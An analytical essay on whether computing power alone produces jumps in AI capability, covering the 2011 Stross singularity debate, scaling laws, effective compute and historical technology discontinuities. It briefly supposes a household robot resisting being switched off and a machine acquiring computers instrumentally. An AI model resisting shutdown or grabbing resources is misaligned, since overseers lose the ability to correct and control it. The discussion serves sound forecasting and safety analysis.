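# Whether computing power alone produces a jump in AI capability, and whether human-like motives must come with it

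## The two questions and the terms they need

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on two claims. The first is that enough computing power will by itself transform what machines can do, without anyone having to build a machine that wants anything. The second is that a generally intelligent machine, meaning one that can deal with most kinds of problem and not only with chess or tax returns, will pursue goals, whether or not they look like human ones. People often argue over the two claims together, so forecasts that machines will quickly become powerful also tend to predict that they will become ambitious.

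The claims answer separate questions. The speed question is how fast AI capability grows, and the goals question is what a capable system pursues, if it pursues anything. "Capability" means what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes and how reliably it does so. For example, a driver who gets into a tight parking space nine times in ten is more capable at parking than one who manages it twice in ten. "Compute", the field's short word for computing power, is an input to capability and means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point.

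Any answer to the speed question is compatible with any answer to the goals question. A translation program could go from clumsy to flawless in a month and still do nothing until someone pastes in a text. A household robot could take forty years to become as competent as a ten-year-old and resist its owner's attempts to switch it off the whole time. Popular accounts tend to overlook this. *What about the Singularity?*, an essay on a University of Michigan website, imagines a machine with human-level intelligence that improves over a weekend beyond anything people can picture. The essay then suggests that the machine might decide to destroy humanity, to leave, or to be good. This combines a claim about speed with a claim about goals, but a machine's rapid improvement does not imply that it will make such decisions.

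### Stross's case against the singularity

A dispute among bloggers in June 2011 shows how easily people can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. The science-fiction novelist Charles Stross, tired of readers assuming he believed in the singularity, published *Three arguments against the singularity*. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) brought it to a wider audience on 22 June. In this dispute, the singularity meant a supposed point at which AI reaches human level, begins to improve itself and leaves people far behind. Two of Stross's arguments concern copying human minds into computers and the idea that the world is a simulation, and the third is about AI.

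Stross argues that superintelligent AI, far beyond any human mind, would have to come by way of AI that equals a human one. Human intelligence arises from human bodies, and it lasted because it helped primates to survive. Those advantages are of little use to a machine or to a customer who wants it to do work. Engineers will therefore probably leave out the annoying parts of a human mind, such as sleep, laziness, emotional instability and "having motivations of its own". He does not want a self-driving car that argues about where to go, or a robot housekeeper that watches sport all day. He concludes that people will get "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", that human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and that superintelligent AI is even less likely.

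This argument gets from a fairly plausible answer to the goals question to an answer to the speed question by changing the meaning of "human-equivalent". At the start the phrase has to mean equal in capability, since a path to superintelligence requires nothing else. By the end it means similar in make-up, with moods and a need for sleep. A machine could match a good engineer at engineering without having moods, which would leave the path to superintelligence open. One reader made nearly this objection in the comments, saying that Stross had dealt with self-improving AI on a human template but not with self-improving AI in general.

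The premise that nobody wants a self-regarding AI is also false. Another commenter said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build one tomorrow if they could. A New Atlantis post hostile to Michael Anissimov, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, quotes his reply to Stross: "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." Wanting to build such a machine is still far from knowing how.

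Stross granted that he could not rule out a "hard take-off", in which a human-equivalent AI rapidly raises itself to something like godhood, and he did not say what probability he meant by "unlikely". A few months earlier, Michael Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* had suggested putting a separate probability on each step toward the Singularity. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the probability of building human-level AI anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. He wrote that a figure of 0.01 would require a deep insight into how human thought works, which he didn't think anyone yet had. Stross's remarks about physiology and evolution fall well short of such an insight.

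### What "motivations of its own" could mean

Some of the trouble lies in the word "motivations", which covers several things that can come apart.

A tool answers or computes when somebody asks. A satellite navigation unit, for example, works out a route and then waits. An agent chooses and carries out actions over time to reach a goal, like a chauffeur who is driving a passenger to the airport and tries the tunnel when the bridge is closed. The car that Stross would like to own doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it has to choose hundreds of actions on the way but leave the choice of destination to him.

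A system is goal-directed if it adjusts its behaviour to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. A thermostat is a very simple case, because it keeps a room at 20 degrees by running the boiler longer when someone opens a window and less when the sun comes in. A musical box is not goal-directed, because it plays the same tune whether the room is full or empty. Few people think that a thermostat wants warmth. The term is useful because an observer can test for goal-directedness by changing the circumstances and watching how the system responds, without settling whether it feels anything. Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. Without the boiler, a thermostat has no other way to warm the room, whereas a cold person would look for a blanket.

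A final goal is one that a system pursues as an end in itself, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. If a woman takes the bus to see her mother, the visit is her final goal and the bus ride is an instrumental one. She would no longer take the bus if her mother moved in next door. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser gave the AI researcher Ben Goertzel the example of a machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Acquiring more computers could be an instrumental goal for that machine.

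Such a machine would have a goal but no human-like motive, meaning a drive of the kind evolution gave people, such as fear of death, ambition, rivalry or curiosity. A girl may especially hate losing at chess to her brother, while a chess program defends its king the same way against every opponent. When a correspondent asked about psychopathic Terminators, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that words like "empathetic" and "psychopathic" would fit an AI only if somebody had programmed it to act like a human.

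By these definitions, most of what Stross expects engineers to leave out is human-like motives and their side effects. A buyer could do without all of them and still want goal-directedness, so that an AI housekeeper keeps looking when the mop is not in its usual cupboard. Even a proposal that Stross takes from another novelist, Karl Schroeder, includes goal-directedness. The proposed AI's sense of self attaches to the person it looks after, so it perceives that person's needs as its own. Stross thinks such an AI is no more likely to raise itself to a higher intelligence with different motives than a right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away. But unlike a hand, this AI has a goal, which is its person's welfare. If it could look after that person better by becoming more capable, self-improvement would be an instrumental goal, even without ambition or self-regard.

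### The replies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had published his own doubts about a singularity at about the same time, and Stross had linked to them. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in *Stross on Singularity*. He found Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument", and noted that most thoughtful singularity enthusiasts would agree with much of it, including the part about designing AI to be solicitous and free of human failings. He argued that even if AIs would differ from humans, we can infer little from that about when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, how local that growth will be, or how fast the world economy will grow as a result. "Local" refers to whether one project pulls ahead of the rest or all of them improve together. These all belong to the speed question, which Hanson had debated at book length with Yudkowsky, a researcher who expected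 very rapid self-improvement. Hanson's objection to Stross's reasoning carries some weight because he shared much of Stross's doubt.

Some comments under the essay did offer relevant arguments on the speed question. One participant argued that chipmakers were close to the limit, with features of about 20 nanometres, and that stacking circuits in layers would cause heat problems and end the fall in costs. Another argued that a human-equivalent program would probably begin like a baby, with months of white noise, because learning to deal with the physical world is hard. Whether or not these arguments are right, they concern compute and learning, and apply equally to machines with and without motives.

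Anissimov and Goertzel attacked the step in Stross's argument about human physiology. According to Kyle Munkittrick, who summarized the quarrel for Discover, they argued that human-level general intelligence need not work or arise the way human intelligence did. Anissimov compared this to flight, which engineers achieved without copying a bird. This is a good answer to Stross, but it settles neither question because it shows at most that a route to such intelligence exists. In Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009), Anissimov draws a much stronger conclusion from the same material. He calls the singularity very likely because people can engineer and enhance intelligence, and because early forms of the technologies for doing so already exist. But the fact that people can improve something doesn't show how fast it will improve. People have engineered and enhanced bridges for thousands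 of years without any runaway improvement.

Goertzel knew how much work remained. In an interview with Dambrot (2011) that same month, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, he said that most of AI's history had consisted of building systems for very particular problems, such as planning and scheduling. In Munkittrick's paraphrase, Goertzel and Anissimov thought superintelligent "friendly" AI was probable given sufficient research. The word "friendly" assumes an answer to the goals question that the argument has not justified, because a mind that works unlike a human one might be kind, hostile or indifferent to people.

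Alex Knapp sided with Stross in his Forbes piece *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011). In the passage reprinted in Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011), he argues that apes, octopuses and parrots reason in ways that differ from human thought in kind, not just in level, and that nobody can yet quantify the gap between human and machine intelligence. By Munkittrick's account, Knapp also argues that even an AI at or beyond human level would not be independent, self-motivated or well-rounded enough to bootstrap itself, that is, to build its own successor and start a chain of ever better ones. Stross had moved from the question of goals to the question of speed without connecting them. Knapp connects them by arguing that an AI without motives would not improve itself.

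That link fails because the motive can be somebody else's, so it does not refute Hanson's "says little". A company that wants better AI can set a tool to work on the problem, look over the results and set it to work again. In Advanced Chess, Knapp's own favourite example, which Garry Kasparov promoted, players consult a computer during the game, and the machine calculates for a person who wants to win. Knapp's argument counts only against a machine that starts to improve itself when nobody has asked it to. His remark about well-roundedness is a separate point about capability, based on the chess programs of the day and on Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and it needs checking against each later system.

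The neuroscientist Edward Boyden (2009) had already described the link more carefully in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point*. He suggested that a very intelligent machine might conclude that inventing an even smarter one is pointless. A machine meant to devise more intelligent machines would therefore need "motivation amplification", a continued desire to pass on self-sustaining motivation. This ties speed to goals, but only in the special case where machines design their successors without people. Boyden offers a thought experiment and no evidence. He also seems to assume that the machine would lose motivation as a person might. A machine with a fixed final goal has an instrumental reason to build a smarter successor if the successor would serve that goal, even if the universe is pointless.

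Munkittrick thought that both sides had forgotten the people. He proposed a "Cybernetic Singularity", in which human minds gradually join with machine calculation. The machine does the work he assigned to the brain's left hemisphere, such as memory and data analysis, and the person supplies creativity and judgement. This answers the question about goals, because they come from the person at the centre. He then concluded that no hard take-off would occur, because interfaces improve a little at a time and no augmented person would get far ahead of the others. He may be right about the pace, but he assumed it, since neither reason follows from having a person at the centre. People would still choose their own goals if their machine half improved tenfold each year instead of by a tenth, and whether others kept up would depend on who could get the equipment.

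### Takeoff, and what people call a jump

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level capability to far beyond it. The term doesn't specify how long this takes, and calling a takeoff "slow" or "fast" can mislead. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed takeoff speeds, using an essay by Christiano with a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano's idea is that in a slow takeoff, AI speeds things up before it reaches superintelligence, so more happens sooner.

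Stross dismissed a hard take-off, a slow one and "any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst" in a single sentence. These are different predictions, and numbers help show how they differ. Suppose a translation system can translate one page without a mistake, and the number of pages it can manage then changes in one of the following ways.

| Year | Fast, smooth growth | Break in the trend | Growth at a rising rate |
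|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32 | 256 | 32,768 |

Smooth growth doubles the figure every year. Like savings at a fixed interest rate, it follows dx/dt = kx, where x is the capability, t is time and k is a constant, so the doubling time, (ln 2)/k, never changes. After ten years the system handles 1,024 pages, which would astonish anyone who had not looked since the start, even though the figure grew by the same factor every year.

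A discontinuity is a break in a trend. Suppose a figure that has doubled every year rises sixteenfold between years 2 and 3, then returns to its old rate. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so four years of progress happened in one. Researchers measure the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate.

With a rising rate, k itself increases. The yearly multiplier in the last column is 2, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, as if the bank raised its interest rate as the balance grew. For this to continue, something has to feed the gains back into the rate. In AI, the usual candidate is AI that does AI research, the mechanism behind what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

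In year 3 the break and the rising rate both stand at 64, so someone who looked at the system only that year couldn't tell them apart. Two years later they differ by a factor of 128. The word "exponential" adds to the confusion, because in everyday speech it commonly suggests the last column, while in mathematics it describes smooth growth. Munkittrick's definition of the singularity has the same ambiguity. In it, an AI builds a more intelligent AI, which builds another, leading to an "exponential explosion". If each generation takes a year and is 10 per cent better than the last, growth is exponential, and capability doubles about every seven years. The rate rises only if a better machine also makes the next improvement larger or sooner, and his definition doesn't include that condition.

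## How more computing power becomes more capability

Computing power improves an AI system only when developers put it to use, and they have three main ways to do so. They can train a larger model on more data, let a finished model reason for longer on each problem, or run the model faster or in more copies.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine what it produces, until it predicts its data better. The developer trains the model once, but longer reasoning takes extra computation every time a person asks a question. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce each one. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer, and a hundred times as many if it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Running more copies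 of a model produces more answers but doesn't improve each one. A thousand copies of a tax program can finish a thousand returns in the time one copy takes to finish one, but they all make the same mistakes.

The three uses compete for the same chips, since a larger model needs more computation for each token it writes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train some small models on far more data than would give the lowest error for the training budget, because small models need less computation to run once trained.

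### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted this curve to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in seven, its loss on that token is ln 7, or about 1.95. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what follows "Yesterday I ran into". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b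 is the extra loss from its limited training. The constants A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, when the parameters are corrected. The total, 6 × N × D, is about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

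Suppose the developer now has 100 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so the new model has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the tokens. The size penalty falls to 0.038 and the data penalty to 0.086, which lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. If the developer had put the whole increase into size, the loss would have fallen only to about 1.87, because the data penalty would not have changed.

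A hundredfold increase in compute thus lowers the loss by 0.12. Most of the original 1.94 is the floor E, which can't be reduced, and the drop halves the part above it. Small differences per token also multiply over a passage, so across 100 tokens, the larger model gives the real text a probability about 200,000 times higher on average.

More direct evidence that such drops in loss matter comes from the 70-billion-parameter model itself, which was built and named Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters, about a quarter of the data and the same compute budget. By the published formula, the two should differ in loss by only about 0.05. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0. On a reading test taken from high-school exams, the scores were 82.3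 and 71.6. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher at college mathematics and formal logic, so a fall in loss shows that a model has improved at some things but not which ones.

### The dispute over the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they worked out model sizes, compute and losses from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20, and their margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse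 still, because it inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent.

The constants still depend on who does the fitting. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, to the runs below 10^21 operations, with a higher floor again. Here is the worked example under all three:

| Fit | Floor (E) | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at 100 times the compute |
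|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 2.02 | 1.95 |

The floor in the last row is higher than the loss that the middle row predicts for the larger model, so at most one of the two fits can be right about what very large training runs achieve. The last fit is the riskiest to use here because it extrapolates to about 60,000 times the compute of any run used to produce it.

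The Chinchilla paper's practical advice has held up better than its numbers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent. They redid the analysis with each possible count and still got about 20 tokens per parameter. In all the fits, more compute lowers the loss smoothly, and each further step down takes many times more compute than the one before.

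### The case for compute

People argued that computing power was what mattered for AI long before anyone could fit a curve relating it to performance. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he put its equivalent at 10^14 instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and predicted human-level AI by 2029. He accepted that hardware would not be enough and expected the software to come from studying the brain.

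Estimates of the brain's computing power are a weak basis for predicting AI capability. At Moravec's rate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first thirty years. Chinchilla's training took nearly six times that, yet the model clearly lacks the general ability of a thirty-year-old. Kurzweil's figure raises the thirty-year total to 10^25, which could explain the gap, but an estimate that can be changed a hundredfold to fit the result has little predictive value.

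Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that seventy years of AI research showed the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the subject, which helped for a while, but then a general method that could use much more computation overtook their approach. He named search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more compute. He did not claim that compute is enough without such methods, which somebody had to invent. Hardware that sits idle until someone invents a method that can use it is known as a hardware overhang.

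The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). OpenAI had just built GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow because it is the easiest way to predict so much varied data. On this view, a model first learns letter frequencies and grammar, which removes most of its prediction error. To reduce the small remaining error, it must keep track of who knows what in a story, or check whether each step of a proof follows from the one before.

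This would explain why small drops in loss can matter so much, though they may not always. Some of the remaining loss must come from things like street numbers and misspellings, and a model can get better at predicting those without becoming any smarter. Progress since GPT-3 has mostly gone in the direction Gwern predicted, but it is harder to say how much of it came from scale.

### Effective compute

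In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) try to combine the contributions into one number, the growth of effective compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result with a third of the arithmetic counts the same as tripling the hardware. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI means artificial superintelligence.

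They estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so each AI system running today could have more copies than there are people on Earth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly growth factors of about 5 for the compute in the largest training runs and 2 to 6 for algorithms, or 10 to 30 combined.

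On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, algorithms account for 45 per cent of that 11.25-fold increase, spending for 38 per cent and better chips for 17 per cent. Better chips, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated, are now the smallest factor. Alone, they would take almost six years to produce the tenfold increase that all three factors together produce in one.

Effective compute is only an input to capability. If it grows tenfold a year, capability could rise by a fixed amount each year, or it could rise in proportion and also grow tenfold. Genewein and colleagues leave this question open. It is hard to settle partly because the answer depends on how capability is measured.

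In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. Each model has a capability and each test a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount of capability, about 0.39 units on their central estimate. But they also found that the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, grows exponentially with capability on this scale. Together, the two relationships imply that ten times the compute lets an AI complete tasks about four times as long. The fourfold figure is shaky because it combines two fits made on different sets of models.

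### Why brute force fails

Genewein and colleagues take Sutton's argument seriously and then limit it. If intelligence is largely search, more compute means more search and so more intelligence. But they point out that, outside toy problems, simply giving more compute to a brute-force search fails in practically every field, including chess.

In chess, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search less than two moves further, counting each side's moves separately. Programs beat grandmasters because they also had ways to discard bad lines early and to judge a position without playing it out. Sutton's account and DeepMind's are compatible on chess, because among programs with these methods, more compute decided which won, but it would have done very little for a program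 without them.

### How much comes from algorithms

We can estimate how much of language models' progress comes from compute by comparing models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Any progress that compute can't explain must come from something else. Ho and colleagues made this comparison for three generations of Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models. They estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would still add around 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with the 0.55 that the best models have been gaining. More than half of progress would then come from something other than raw compute.

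The error bars are very wide, however. Two generations of Llama imply yearly gains of four- or fivefold, the third implies a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps a small model as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this assumption.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it failed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team took a small modern model and removed the improvements from those years one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested improved it less than tenfold, which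 was less than the product of their separate gains because some of their effects overlapped.

They then trained models of various sizes, comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage increases with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the transformer at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gap is 352-fold. Splitting compute between model size and data by the Chinchilla rule, rather than an earlier, mistaken one, contributes another factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Changes that help equally at every size contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the three factors come to about 3,360, and the two that depend on scale account for 88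 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, it is misleading to multiply hardware, spending and algorithms as separate factors. A company that stopped enlarging its training runs would lose both the growth in compute and a good part of the growth in efficiency. The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer with a later refinement that makes it twice as efficient at any size. As it is trained at ever larger scales, its measured advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over a plain transformer stays at a factor of two.

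Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments. A better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better, and they did not test improvements in data. The transformer's share of the total gain was only about 20 per cent in the 2024 estimate, against 72 per cent here, so the size of its contribution is far from settled.

Some newer evidence also suggests that better algorithms can produce large gains without larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Larger budgets can't explain this gain, because the target stayed the same and the runs that reach it have become smaller.

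Computing power seems to have mattered more for advancing the most capable models, while better algorithms have mattered more for matching earlier models with less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among the top scorers, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, far more than any estimated gain from shared methods or from a company's private ones. Among the smallest models able to score at least 15 per cent, performance rose slightly even as compute fell, mostly because of better techniques.

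### When a better model used less

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5 (But GPT-6 Probably Won't)* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. This is an estimate, because OpenAI hadn't published the figures.

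GPT-5 was plainly better than GPT-4.5. On the scale from Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. Going by the Llama models, a gain of that size from training compute alone would have taken between 16 and 110 times as much compute. Ordinary algorithmic progress can't account for the gain either, because at sixfold a year it would be equivalent to about 2.5 times as much compute over the half-year between the two releases.

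GPT-5 used compute differently from GPT-4.5. Most of GPT-4.5's compute went into pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text. GPT-5 relied more on reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and it could write out long working before answering. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the largest training run always produces the best model. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that more compute improves capability, because GPT-5 uses more compute on hard questions and its training total leaves out the experiments that led to the training method.

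Reasoning also improves with more compute. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that the accuracy of its o1 model rose steadily each time it multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning or for working on an answer. On a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, while the older GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent. Letting a trained scoring program choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent, a gain of nineteen points over a single attempt for a thousand times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about tenfold, with much higher running costs.

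Reinforcement learning may also run into a ceiling. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, rising and then flattening as compute increases. Some design choices change how high the ceiling is, while others change only how fast a model approaches it. If a recipe has a low ceiling, more compute only gets the model there sooner. Developers have kept investing anyway. Genewein and colleagues write that the later stages of training have begun to match and even overtake pretraining in compute use.

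### Many fast copies

The strongest argument that computing power alone can produce a jump in AI capability doesn't depend on any individual system becoming smarter. Genewein and colleagues imagine running millions or billions of copies of an AI as capable as an ordinary person, each orders of magnitude faster than a human. They find it hard to see how this could fail to produce superintelligence, even though every copy remains at human level.

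Their standard for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. If there were 20,000 experts, that would be 200,000 years of work, which a million copies running at ten times human speed would finish in about a week. Unlike the employees of a large company, the copies need no hiring or years of schooling, and what one learns can be shared with all the others.

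But more hours of work may not bring proportionally more results. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow or a bridge to settle, even infinitely fast thinkers can finish it at most ten times faster. Identical copies of an AI may also share blind spots, so a million of them could agree on the same wrong answer. Human organisations gain a lot from having members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far groups of near-identical AIs can gain in the same way. o1's exam results suggest that copies help most when a person or a program can pick out the good attempts, since a thousand attempts are much less useful if nobody can tell which ones are good.

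The argument also starts from a human-level system, which compute hasn't been shown to produce without new methods. It is best read as a claim about what happens after that point. If it holds, progress wouldn't have to stop at human level for want of a further breakthrough, as long as the supply of chips and electricity kept growing. (When the copies do AI research themselves, the compute for their experiments becomes another limit.)

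### The limits of data

Training a larger model also takes more text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

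If the supply of training data ended at 14 trillion tokens, the amount in the worked example after its hundredfold increase, the data penalty would stay at 0.086 under the scaling law's published constants. Even an infinitely large model couldn't get below a loss of about 1.78. The model in the example had already reached 1.81, so almost all further spending on size would be wasted, however cheap chips became.

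That assumes the kind of data and the way models learn from it stay fixed, but developers are trying to change both. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks, but also cite the argument that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from each token. Compute can also produce data. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Similarly, a language model can attempt a problem many times, keep the successful attempts and train on them.

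Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that when a model trains on its own unfiltered output, its performance levels off or gets worse. AlphaZero avoided this because the rules of the game determined who had won. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against its tests. In legal strategy or marriage counselling, judging whether advice worked takes months, and people may not agree. In those fields, more compute lets a developer generate more text to train on but doesn't help them tell which of it is right.

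## Whether steady growth in computing power produces sudden jumps

A language model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows, but the abilities people care about, such as checking an invoice or repairing a program, could still appear suddenly. To find out whether they do, researchers need a definition of "suddenly" that they can apply to a graph.

### Measuring a jump in years

The most developed definition of a jump comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a study of past technologies by the research project AI Impacts. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and was 600 when last measured, five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

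The same method works for a quantity that doubles at a steady pace. The translation system described earlier achieved four years of doubling in one year, a discontinuity of three years. AI Impacts records only discontinuities of at least ten years, and calls them large if they are at least 100 years. It calls a discontinuity robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation.

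AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress is high for AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a jump of three years' progress is like getting a thousand times the compute overnight, but AI Impacts wouldn't record it.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly, many of them from questions it asked on Facebook and Quora. According to Discover, the project offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the span of bridges to deaths from syphilis, and found a discontinuity of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities.

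| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
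| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

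Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight in 1919 shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had gradually become faster since 1903, but none could compete for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed all at once. Grace estimates that a Wright Flyer with enough range would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

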